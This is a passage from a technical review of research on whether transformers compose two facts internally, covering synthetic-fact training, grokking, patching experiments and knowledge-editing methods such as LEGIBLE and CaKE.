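A network could also apply two relations in order without representing the bridge entity's name. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that an idealised transformer can do this. In their construction for single facts, a subject's vector contains the answer for each relation in a separate block, and the feedforward layer selects the block for the relation in the question.

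For two hops, the vector can contain the answers to every pair of relations. With 20 relations, the vector for *Ulysses* would need 400 blocks, one for each pair. When the network processes "author", it keeps only the 20 blocks with facts about the author, such as birthplace and spouse. When it then processes "city of birth", it selects Dublin from those. After the first step, the vector contains the facts about Joyce needed for the second step, but perhaps not his name.

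A logit lens might then not detect the name, even though the intermediate state would still work with any of the 20 second relations. Researchers would therefore need to insert that state into questions with several other second relations before concluding that the model answered directly.

The proof shows that such a network is possible, but not that language models work this way. The number of blocks grows quickly with the number of relations, so a real model probably has room for them only for common combinations. Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear maps can often recover single facts from subject vectors in five pretrained models, but that doesn't show that the vectors also contain answers to two-hop questions.

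### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have estimated a separate map for each hop in a pretrained model, chained the two, and compared the result with the model's answers to two-hop questions. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* uses "composition" to mean combining one relation with one subject, such as "has colour" with "banana", rather than chaining two relations.

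Shalev and colleagues come closest in pretrained models. They used 6,547 questions about an attribute of the country where a celebrity was born, such as its calling code. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score 117 countries, then fitted a linear map from these scores to the model's final scores for the possible answers. From about two thirds of the way up the network, the country scores explained, on average, more than half of the variation in the final scores. The country scores were also more informative than the possible answers' own scores in the same layers.

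The same map still explained more than 30% of the variation for invented people. A model can't have memorised the calling code for someone who doesn't exist, although an invented name might suggest a country. These results are consistent with a second map that acts on whatever countries the first hop suggests.

If that second map is linear, it maps a mixture of candidates to the same mixture of their answers. A vector that is 70% Italy and 30% France would produce one that is 70% Rome and 30% Paris. Sequential composition and parallel recall would then be the same operation, applied to a single candidate in the first case and to a mixture in the second.

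But Shalev and colleagues fitted their map to two-hop questions, so it may reflect any regular association between countries and answers. They also didn't change the country scores to see whether the answer changed with them. A more convincing test would fit the map to questions that name the country, then apply it unchanged to questions about celebrities.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) multiplied relation matrices for a small model trained from scratch on invented families. Each matrix scores a pair of people rather than turning a subject into an object, and the score sᵀMo should be high when o is the right relative of s. Both vectors come from the same layer and the same position in a name, so no T is needed. The product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" identified fathers with high accuracy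 in the middle layers. This worked in a model that had learned to infer unseen family facts but not in one that hadn't.

The relations in that model therefore fit together as composition requires. But the model had also learned "father" directly, and each fact it was given contained only one relation, so the result doesn't show that the network multiplies the matrices when it answers a question.

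A direct test in a pretrained model could use landmarks, countries and capitals. Researchers would estimate the landmark-to-country and country-to-capital maps from single-fact prompts, and T from pairs of vectors for the same country, such as one taken just before the model writes "Iraq" and one just after it reads "Iraq". They could then check whether the chain predicts the model's two-hop answers, including its mistakes, better than a combined map does. Since a combined map could predict the answers equally well, they would also have to insert the chain's predicted country vectors into the model and check whether its answers change accordingly.

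The choice of relations would limit what such a test could show. Country relations have some of the best linear maps, but models are also most likely to use shortcuts on them. Questions such as "Who is the father of this person's mother?" would be harder to answer by a shortcut, but the Jacobian method gives poor maps for both the mother and father relations.

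## Models trained from scratch on artificial facts

Researchers can rarely rule out that a pretrained model's training text contained the answer to a two-hop question. They also can't be sure that the text presented each fact in a way the model could use for composition. To avoid both problems, they can invent the facts and train a small model on them from scratch, so that they know every fact and combination in the training data. They usually assign the facts at random, so the model can't guess an answer from a name or from which facts usually occur together.

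### A delayed jump from memorising to composing

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that most later ones build on. Its artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one token, so a two-hop question has three tokens: an entity, the first relation and the second relation.

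The model trains on all 40,000 single facts and on some two-hop questions with their answers. These questions use only 95% of the facts, called in-distribution facts. The other 2,000, called out-of-distribution facts, appear only on their own. If Joyce's birth in Dublin were an out-of-distribution fact, the model would train on that fact but never on a two-hop question that depends on it.

In one run, the training set had 7.2 two-hop examples for each in-distribution fact, or about 274,000 in total. After about 14,000 training steps, an eight-layer model built like GPT-2 got over 99% of the training examples right, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions built from in-distribution facts was still no higher than 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, this accuracy was close to 100%, a late jump known as grokking. On questions that combined two out-of-distribution facts, accuracy was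 still zero after 2 million steps.

The jump came sooner when there were more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the set of facts while keeping the number of examples per fact constant did not make the jump come sooner.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than its amount. But in their worlds, the number of examples per fact also determines what share of the possible combinations the model has seen. About 19 in-distribution facts can follow each fact, so 7.2 examples per fact cover about 38% of the possible combinations, and 18 cover about 95%. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the number of examples per fact or the share of combinations seen is what matters. The difference is important for natural text, which probably repeats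 popular combinations many times but contains only a tiny share of the possible ones.

### Two copies of the facts

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find out how the trained model answers, and found an unusually clear case of sequential composition. By layer 5, the model has looked up the first fact, and the bridge entity is present at the position of the first relation. The upper three layers then combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact.

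The bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 before the jump, when the model was probably still answering from memory. During the long training that followed, the layer 5 hidden state came to influence the answer much more strongly.

Because the two lookups happen in different layers, the network needs two copies of any fact it uses in both hops. This still takes less storage than memorising. A model that memorised everything would store 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 combined ones, while a model that composes needs at most 80,000 entries. Wang and colleagues think this difference in storage is why the jump happens. Their training uses weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights and so favours solutions that store less. As they expected, stronger weight decay made the jump come sooner.

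This also explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. Training gives the model no incentive to store a second copy of a fact that is never needed for a second hop, so the fact is stored only in the lower layers, which is too early for the second hop to use it.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The model had to identify, for example, which of two entities is older. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After similarly long training, it answered correctly even when both ages were out-of-distribution facts.

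### Only the second hop fails

In the two-hop test, the out-of-distribution questions used such facts in both hops, so the failure didn't show which hop was responsible. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the hops separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated that test in a world of the same size, with an eight-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps. The table shows the model's final accuracy.

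| First fact | Second fact | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 3,000 | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | 3,000 | Over 80% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | 3,000 | Near 0% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | 1,987 | Near 0% |

In both studies, the models first memorised their training data, then learned to answer new questions built from in-distribution facts, and only later learned to use an out-of-distribution fact in the first hop. They never learned to use one in the second hop. Ye and colleagues found the same limit in three-hop questions, where only the first fact could be out-of-distribution.

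A model's ability to use a fact in the second hop depends on whether it has seen the fact used there in training. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second hop of every training question but still allowed them in first hops. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, and did as well as before on the rest. The more often a fact appeared in the second hop during training, the sooner the model learned to use it there.

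The first hop is easier because a two-hop question starts with the same two tokens as a single fact. The model's hidden state at the first relation depends only on those tokens, so it is the same in both cases. Learning a single fact therefore shapes the hidden state that the second hop will use. The second hop is harder because its subject is an input token in a single fact, but in a two-hop question it exists only as a hidden state in the middle of the network.

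Even the first hop did not always generalise. In one set of runs, Ye and colleagues found that it did when 20% of the facts were out-of-distribution, but not when 50% or 70% were.

Whether a model with these limits has learned composition is debatable. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) sets a stricter standard. If the second hop works only for entities already used as bridges, it treats this as a product of the two-hop training examples, not as general composition. Its test uses two separate worlds of 5,000 facts each. The model learns the single facts of both worlds but sees two-hop sentences about only one, and then has to answer two-hop questions about the other. The eight-layer models above use the bridge entity but wouldn't meet this standard.

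### Whether an entity has one representation

The upper layers can use Joyce as a bridge entity only if they can identify him regardless of which fact led the model to him. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests this by patching hidden states. In the *Ulysses* example, this would mean replacing the layer-5 hidden state at "author" with the one from the single fact that Joyce wrote *Dubliners*. If the model represents Joyce the same way in both cases, it should still answer Dublin.

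The answer could also stay the same because the model ignores the replaced state. To check this, the researchers replaced it with random noise instead, and accuracy dropped. They also made sure the answer wasn't already present at the position of the second relation, by replacing the hidden state there with one from a question with a different answer.

Early in training, the model seldom gave the right answer after the swap. Swapping in states from in-distribution facts started to produce the right answer when the model began to answer new in-distribution questions correctly. States from out-of-distribution facts did so later, when the model began to correctly answer questions whose first hop was an out-of-distribution fact. This suggests that the first hop generalises because the model comes to represent the entity in one consistent way, although the matching timing doesn't prove it.

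Representing an entity consistently isn't enough for a model to answer correctly. Ye and colleagues found that, in three-hop questions and in larger models, the hidden states for the same entity became similar well before accuracy rose. It also isn't enough that the bridge entity can be read from the hidden states, since the logit lens could already do this in 92% of cases with in-distribution facts while their model was still memorising.

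A model may be able to compose relations without the bridge entity being readable. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left the in-distribution single facts out of training but kept the two-hop questions built from them. At first the model could answer questions about some of the omitted facts, so it could name the bridge entity. It later lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. The tasks in which Khandelwal and Pavlick found no bridge entity could therefore still involve composition.

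### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes that training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look up facts. The lower layers find the answer to a single-hop question by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output.

To test this, the researchers looked for a matrix W that predicts the last layer's hidden state from the state at an earlier layer ℓ:

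h(last) ≈ W h(ℓ).

For single facts, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 onwards. For two-hop questions, the fit at the second relation was much worse at layer 5 but improved in later layers.

The matrix would probably fit much less well if the answer weren't already present at layer 5, because the facts are random, the same matrix has to serve all 200 relations, and the researchers tested it on examples they hadn't used for the fit. In general, a good linear fit doesn't always mean that a network has already found the answer, since a relation map can itself be linear. The researchers also measured how similar the predicted and actual vectors are, not how often the prediction gives the right answer.

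The researchers also blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the subject greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

The strongest evidence comes from extra training that the researchers gave layers 6 to 8 on the out-of-distribution facts. They presented each fact as a pair of hidden states, one for the subject and one for the relation, in the form that layer 5 produces during a two-hop question. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts. Accuracy on the two-hop questions the model had failed rose substantially within 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training had barely improved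 it. The model could therefore use these facts in the second hop once its upper layers had learned them.

The form of the extra training matters too. In another version, the upper half of the network received the ordinary input vectors for the subject and the relation. Accuracy rose to almost 100% on questions where only the second fact was out-of-distribution. But it was about 6% on questions where only the first fact was, compared with over 80% after ordinary training. In the same study, sharing weights between the two halves of the network repaired most of the failure by removing the need for a second copy.

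### Teaching the model that Joyce is Joyce

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to repair the second hop by changing only the training data. They added one example for each bridge entity, in which the model receives the entity and has to return it. Without these examples, an artificial dataset doesn't require the model to treat Joyce as the same entity when he is the answer to one question and when he is the subject of another.

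The main experiments include no two-hop training examples. The subjects, bridge entities and answers form three separate sets. The facts use between one and nine first relations and a single second relation. With one first relation, models trained on the identity examples answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose to nine, both in GPT-2 and in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma.

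Lin and colleagues think that these models mostly use a shortcut. They explain it with a much simpler network, in which each input token gives a fixed number of points to each possible output, and the output with the highest total wins. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Input token | Joyce | Kafka | Dublin | Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Joyce | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
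| Author | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| City of birth | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

For "*Ulysses*, author", the totals are 5 for Joyce, 2 for Kafka, 1 for Dublin and 0 for Prague, so the network answers Joyce. Adding "city of birth" changes the totals to 2 for Joyce, −1 for Kafka, 4 for Dublin and 3 for Prague, so it answers Dublin. The relations only raise the totals for authors or cities as a group. Dublin's one-point lead over Prague comes directly from *Ulysses*, so the network doesn't need to identify Joyce first.

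*Ulysses* gets this point because training favours tables whose rows share the same patterns. Joyce's row favours both Joyce and Dublin because of the identity example and the fact about his birthplace. The row for *Ulysses* must also favour Joyce, and the simplest solution is to copy the whole pattern from Joyce's row. Lin and colleagues prove, for the case with one first relation and under some technical assumptions, that this simple network answers two-hop questions correctly with identity examples and fails without them.

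Adding up points is unreliable when a book has, say, both an author and a translator, because *Ulysses* would then give points to both people's birthplaces regardless of which one the question is about. GPT-2's accuracy fell as the number of first relations grew, much as the simple network's did, which suggests that it used a similar shortcut. Accuracy recovered substantially with stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights. The hidden state for a subject and its first relation also became more like the one for the bridge entity, so these models may have composed the facts instead.

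### Putting single facts where the second hop needs them

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* tried identity examples in a harder world, where any of 20 relations could appear in either hop, and they didn't help at all. Its remedy was to add a second version of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, such as "placeholder, Joyce, city of birth". This makes the relation the third token, the same position as the second relation in a two-hop question.

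The training data also included the usual two-hop examples built from in-distribution facts. A GPT-2-like model eventually answered all the questions that combined two out-of-distribution facts, although it had never seen those facts in a two-hop example.

The researchers then removed one part of the training data at a time. Without the two-hop examples, the model failed on in-distribution questions too. When only some of the out-of-distribution facts had a version with the placeholder, the model generalised only partly. It didn't generalise at all when none of the in-distribution facts had one. The researchers suggest that in-distribution facts connect the placeholder format to composition, because they appear in training both with the placeholder and in two-hop questions.

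It's unclear why moving a fact by one position should help if the problem is that the upper layers don't store it. Joyce is still an ordinary input token in the new format, so the lower layers could look up his birthplace as before. Perhaps the model has learned from two-hop questions to process any relation in the third position in its upper layers, so it stores these facts there too. The study reports only accuracy, so this explanation is a guess.

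The success was also in a small world of 200 entities, each with all 20 relations. In a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy rose more slowly and hadn't reached 100% when training ended.

### People who never appear in combined statements

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses sentences, which are closer to natural text. They describe 100,000 invented people, their friends and enemies, and six attributes of each person, such as birthplace and employer. For half of the people, the pretraining text can also include combined statements, such as where someone's friend was born. The other half never appear in such statements, and their friends and enemies all come from that same half.

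The researchers tested nine ways of adding to the pretraining text, using sentences, structured records or both. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people in the first group. The table shows two-hop accuracy for five of the nine. The exposed people are those in the first group whose two-hop questions weren't used in fine-tuning.

| Combined statements added | Exposed people | Held-out people |
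|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave the friend or enemy unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Records that leave the friend or enemy unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| Records that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine versions raised accuracy for held-out people above chance. A lack of single facts doesn't explain this, because even on questions for which the model had learned both facts, it got 0% right for held-out people, compared with 60% for exposed people in the version with all four kinds of statement.

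The result for exposed people is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because the pretraining text may have included the tested combinations. The test questions about these people were new to fine-tuning, but the combined statements in pretraining were drawn from the whole exposed group. The model could have recalled "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" as a memorised fact. That would explain why three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, since the text contained no three-hop statements. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to compose facts.

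The failure for held-out people is also less specific than the results with four kinds of question, because it does not show which hop fails. The held-out and exposed groups have no links between them, so a question about a held-out person uses out-of-distribution facts in both hops. If some held-out people had friends in the exposed group, researchers could test whether the first hop generalises in sentences as it does in symbols.

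### From artificial facts to natural text

Several findings about large models would make sense if those models also need a second copy of each fact. For example, inserting a bridge entity into the later layers of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 helped little, as one would expect if those layers lack many of the facts. The contrast between countries and years in SOCRATES also fits, if Yang and colleagues are right that text combines facts through a country more often than through a year.

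Ye and colleagues argue that the proportions in their training data resemble those in natural text, because combined facts are probably more common than isolated ones and most entities appear in many connections. But natural text often names the bridge entity, as in "James Joyce, the author of *Ulysses*, was born in Dublin". In the experiment with invented people, statements that named the friend or enemy did not help by themselves.

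Natural text also repeats a fact in many forms. It may refer to Joyce as "the novelist" or "the author of *Ulysses*" before giving his birthplace. The model then has to identify him, so it could learn the fact in its upper layers. Pronouns alone don't seem to be enough, since the invented biographies contain sentences that start with "He" and the model still failed on held-out people. The researchers leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace combined statements.

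Pretrained models may also start with advantages that models trained from scratch lack. They can copy a word from their input, and Lin and colleagues think this ability serves much the same purpose as their identity examples. The deeper backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found could serve as the second copy of a fact, even if the model never saw that fact used in a second hop.

Lin and colleagues also looked for their shortcut in pretrained models they had fine-tuned on single facts. They left the first relation out of two-hop prompts, as in "*Ulysses* was born in the city of". The correct answer became more likely after fine-tuning, especially for questions the models had newly learned to answer. This may mean the models link the book directly to the city. But a novel has no birthplace, so a model might instead infer the missing author and then compose the two facts.

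The artificial questions also use a different word order. They put the entity first, so the model computes the first hop before it sees the second relation. In "the birthplace of the author of *Ulysses*", both relations come before the entity, so the argument for why the first hop generalises does not apply in the same form.

The models in these experiments are also small. In the experiments with invented people, increasing GPT-2 from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference, but current models are far larger. The data requirements could be a more serious obstacle. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops.

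Newer models' success on Greenblatt's questions doesn't show that they compose relations internally. For the question about Tesla and radon, for example, the training text may have described the number 86 indirectly and then used the fact that radon is element 86.

Researchers could test this on OLMo's public training text by counting how often each second fact follows a description of its subject instead of the subject's name. If large models learn the way the small ones do, this count should predict two-hop accuracy better than the total number of times the fact appears. The same count for the first fact should matter much less.

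## Facts added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of new text. Researchers can use it to teach invented facts to a model that already knows language and many real facts, then test whether the model can compose the new ones. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) did this with 693 pairs of linked facts. One pair states that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. If a model can then say where Russ's spouse was born, it can't have memorised the link between Russ and Showing, because no text stated it.

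### Two invented facts

The training data presented each fact as a question and answer in 30 wordings, with the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, it also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions about these pairs served as the test.

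All four fine-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, none did better than chance.

A model could give the right city extra probability without ranking it first. To check for this, the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to the right answers with those they gave to answers shuffled between questions. The two were nearly the same throughout training, so neither model detectably favored the right city.

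Balesni and colleagues then tried to force the two steps. They first made the model store the facts in the right order, with the first hop in lower layers than the second, which didn't help. Next, they added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next token, and c sets the weight of the extra term. In one version, L_aux is high when the logit lens doesn't show the bridge entity, Hay, in a chosen hidden state. In the other, L_aux is high when that hidden state points in a different direction from the model's input vector for "Hay". Neither version improved immediate answers.

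The extra term fell to zero on the training questions, but the models didn't learn to produce the right bridge entity for the test questions. These experiments therefore don't show what would have happened if the models had produced the right one.

Llama answered some test questions immediately when each training document contained both facts of a pair. This is weak evidence of composition, because "Showing" then comes shortly after "Russ" in the same text, and the model can learn to link them directly. Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt stated the two facts among ten other pairs.

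### One invented fact and one real fact

The 2024 paper concluded that language models have no general ability to compose facts internally. The researchers revised it in 2025, dropped the word "curse" from the title, and now conclude that models can do this under some conditions.

The conclusion changed because of a new experiment that combines an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The two-hop questions were about properties of her favourite language, such as its creator. The model had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its pretraining.

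The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

Some of that 20% probably comes from guessing, since few programming languages are well known. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi repeated the test with 18 such sets. Llama 3 8B scored 8% before fine-tuning on the invented facts and 17% afterwards. The improvement is small but hard to dismiss, because the model could learn Nadia's favourite language only from the fine-tuning.

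Balesni and colleagues regard above-chance accuracy here as conclusive, because the model can't have memorised a link between Nadia and Odersky. But it could still have used a shortcut like the one Lin and colleagues analysed. Fine-tuning could give Nadia's name some of Scala's associations, including Odersky, and the model would then reach the answer without first identifying Scala.

### Why the failure may not carry over to pretrained facts

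The models fail completely with two invented facts, but they may still succeed with facts from pretraining. The invented entity Hay appears in only two facts, as the answer in one and the subject of the other. A real entity such as Scala appears in many texts and in both roles, which should make a model much more likely to represent it the same way in both.

The fine-tuning also lasted only one pass through the data. Models trained from scratch on artificial facts often needed much more training after memorising their examples before they began to compose.

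The revised paper suggests that the model fails because nothing in the training makes it represent Hay the same way as an answer and as a subject. But this doesn't explain why the test with Scala sometimes works even though the fine-tuning presents Scala only as an answer, and the researchers leave that question open.

Part of the answer may be how many copies of each fact the model stores. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimates how much information transformers need to store to answer two-hop questions. Its results support the idea that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer immediately, but only once if it writes out the steps. Pretraining may already have stored the second copy of facts about Scala, while a few repetitions of Hay's birthplace may not be enough to store one.

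### Replacing a fact the model already knows

Researchers can change a fact about a real person instead of adding facts about an invented person. They call this knowledge editing. One edit in the MQuAKE dataset makes Iwakura Tomomi, a Japanese statesman, a citizen of New Zealand. The two-hop question then asks who heads the government of his country of citizenship. Any answer the model had memorised before the edit would now be wrong, so the edit also guards against memorisation.

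Shi used 213 two-hop questions in which the first fact is new and the model has to supply the second from what it already knows. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on one edit at a time, using a sentence that states the new fact and six rewordings of it. The models then recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Before editing, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts.

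Many of the wrong answers were the new bridge entity itself. For example, after learning that the band The Fireballs came from England, Qwen2.5 answered "England" when asked for the head of state of the band's country.

To find out what the model represents at the bridge, Shi compared two hidden states. One, h, comes from the end of the phrase in the question that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country where Iwakura Tomomi holds citizenship". The other, e, is the unedited model's hidden state at "New Zealand" in the sentence "This is about New Zealand". The distance between them is

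‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

which is zero if the two are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it, so fine-tuning had moved the state slightly further from the new entity. The state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. The model could therefore say that Iwakura was a citizen of New Zealand while the phrase describing his country still mostly represented Japan.

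### The LEGIBLE loss

Shi proposes a training method called LEGIBLE, which adds two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep).

- **L_LM** trains the model to state the new fact, using the same sentences as ordinary fine-tuning.
- **L_read** is the distance defined above, averaged over a few descriptions of the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Iwakura Tomomi". Reducing it makes the hidden state at the end of each description more like the one for "New Zealand".
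- **L_keep** applies the same kind of distance to three other people, but its targets are their own hidden states from before the edit. It discourages the model from making everyone a New Zealander.

Both new terms act at the layer where the reading window ends, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The edited model generates the descriptions itself, and the training includes no two-hop questions.

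The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The scoring is generous, counting an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the model's short output for either of two wordings of the question. A stricter rule requires the right answer to come first and rejects outputs that also name the bridge entity or the old answer. Under this rule, LEGIBLE scores 45% to 53%, ordinary fine-tuning 11% to 21%, and the unedited models 30% to 37% with their original facts. The ranking is the same, but the strict scores suggest the models still fail about half the questions even with LEGIBLE.

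About a quarter of the questions repeat word for word one of the descriptions used in training. LEGIBLE did about as well on the others, so it didn't just learn to recognise particular phrases.

The choice of target makes a large difference. Shi also tried pulling the hidden state towards two other vectors for the new entity, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy was 22% to 23% with the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, and 25% to 27% with the vector that represents the name at the model's input. These vectors resemble the two targets that Balesni and colleagues had tried.

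On two-hop questions about invented people and real entities, Llama 3 8B scored 16% to 22% with the two extra losses and 49% with LEGIBLE. It scored 67% when the question named the real entity, leaving only the second hop.

### How much of the composing machinery is intact

Shi concludes that fine-tuned models can still reason with a new fact, and that fine-tuning just stores it in the wrong form. The best evidence comes from models that had learned the new facts by ordinary fine-tuning or another existing method. Without further training, he replaced only the hidden state at the end of the bridge description with the one for the new entity. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, and reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. When he inserted the state for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy never exceeded 20%.

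So the second hop still works in many cases where the fine-tuned model gives a wrong answer. But the same replacement worked better in all three unedited models, at 57% to 68%. Fine-tuning may have damaged the second hop, or other tokens may still carry information about the old entity.

Fine-tuning changed more than the one fact. On questions about the same relation for other subjects, the fine-tuned models correctly answered only 26% to 42% of those the unedited models had got right. LEGIBLE did better, preserving 46% to 66%, but still lost many correct answers.

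Shi also compared 18 training methods and settings in Qwen2.5. For each, he measured the share of layers in the reading window where the hidden state is closer to the new bridge entity than to the old one. This share correlates strongly with accuracy (r = 0.95), but many of the 18 are variants of LEGIBLE, so they aren't independent evidence.

The same link appears among individual questions. With three methods that don't train the model to represent the bridge as LEGIBLE does, accuracy was 36% to 45% on questions where the state was closer to the new entity in most of the window, and 14% to 24% on the rest. Even the higher figures are well below LEGIBLE's, perhaps because a state can be closer to the new entity and still be far from it.

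Models compose new facts more often than facts they learned in pretraining, which is surprising, but the two cases aren't directly comparable. LEGIBLE trains the model to treat "the country of citizenship of Iwakura Tomomi" almost as another name for New Zealand, so the model has learned most of the first hop before it gets the two-hop question. It had no such training on the original facts.

Shi therefore gave original facts in Qwen2.5 the same treatment, without changing what they state. He then asked two-hop questions whose single facts the model knew and whose second relation hadn't appeared in the training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Some of the model's everyday failures therefore also seem to start with a poorly formed bridge entity.

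The repair works only for the facts that the training rewrites. After Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on other facts of that relation was 56%, compared with 54% before, so the model hadn't learned to perform the first hop better in general.

### Two new facts remain a separate problem

The model already knew every bridge entity in these experiments. For example, it had a usable hidden state for New Zealand and knew who led the country. An unedited model has no such state or knowledge for Hay, whom Balesni and colleagues invented, so LEGIBLE has no ready target. Researchers could first teach the model where Hay was born, save its hidden state for "This is about Hay", and use that state as the target when teaching it that Russ is married to Hay. If the model still couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born, the form of the first-hop fact wouldn't fully explain the failure.

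Results from AlphaEdit, a different editing method, suggest a second problem. AlphaEdit writes a new fact into the early feedforward layers, where the subject's name triggers it. Shi found that models edited this way answered 46% to 53% of the 213 questions correctly without any special treatment of the bridge. But when the new fact was the second hop and the first came from pretraining, they answered only 6% to 12% correctly. In that case, the new fact's subject is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name, so it probably isn't represented in the early layers in time to trigger the new fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that models trained from scratch have similar trouble when a fact has never appeared as a second hop.

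Ordinary fine-tuning seems to avoid this problem, with accuracy of 81% to 89% on questions that end in the newly learned object, but the model may be giving that object too readily. For example, a model trained to say that the capital of Japan is some other city may give that city whenever a question asks for a capital. It would then answer these questions correctly without identifying Japan. The damage to other facts of the same relation makes this quite likely.

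The failure with Russ, Hay and Showing could therefore have two causes. Fine-tuning may leave "Russ's spouse" in a form the second hop can't use, and it may also store Hay's birthplace only where the second hop can't reach it.

### Training on practice questions

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a model needs practice using a new fact. They divided the two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, even though it could recall both facts, into two groups. In the first group, the model could use the same second fact when a different first hop led to it. In the second group, it never used that fact successfully in a two-hop question.

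They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token. They found it in 60% of the first group, nearly as often as in correctly answered questions (68%), but in only 18% of the second. When it did appear in the second group, it first appeared at layer 21 on average, compared with layer 13 for correct answers. In the first group, the entity may therefore be present but too weak to trigger the second hop.

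CaKE is meant to fix both problems by fine-tuning the model on short exercises built around the new fact. Suppose a person has become a citizen of Japan. In one exercise, three people wear different coloured clothes and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it has to identify the person before it can use the new fact. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions the person's country, so the new fact is the first hop. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, which keeps the answers to the test questions out of the training text.

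On a version of MQuAKE with two to four hops, CaKE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 57%, compared with 25% for simple fine-tuning. The difference was smaller for the 70B model, which scored 63% with CaKE and 50% with simple fine-tuning.

The simple fine-tuning in that comparison may have been unusually weak. When Shi tested Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions only, fine-tuning with six rewordings scored 68% and CaKE scored 75%. Scores also depend heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 300 two-hop questions Shi used for Qwen2.5, 241 have the newly learned object as their answer, so a model can often get them right just by repeating it. On the 213 questions where the new fact is only the first hop, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, in which the model writes its own multi-hop practice questions, scored 34% to 38%.

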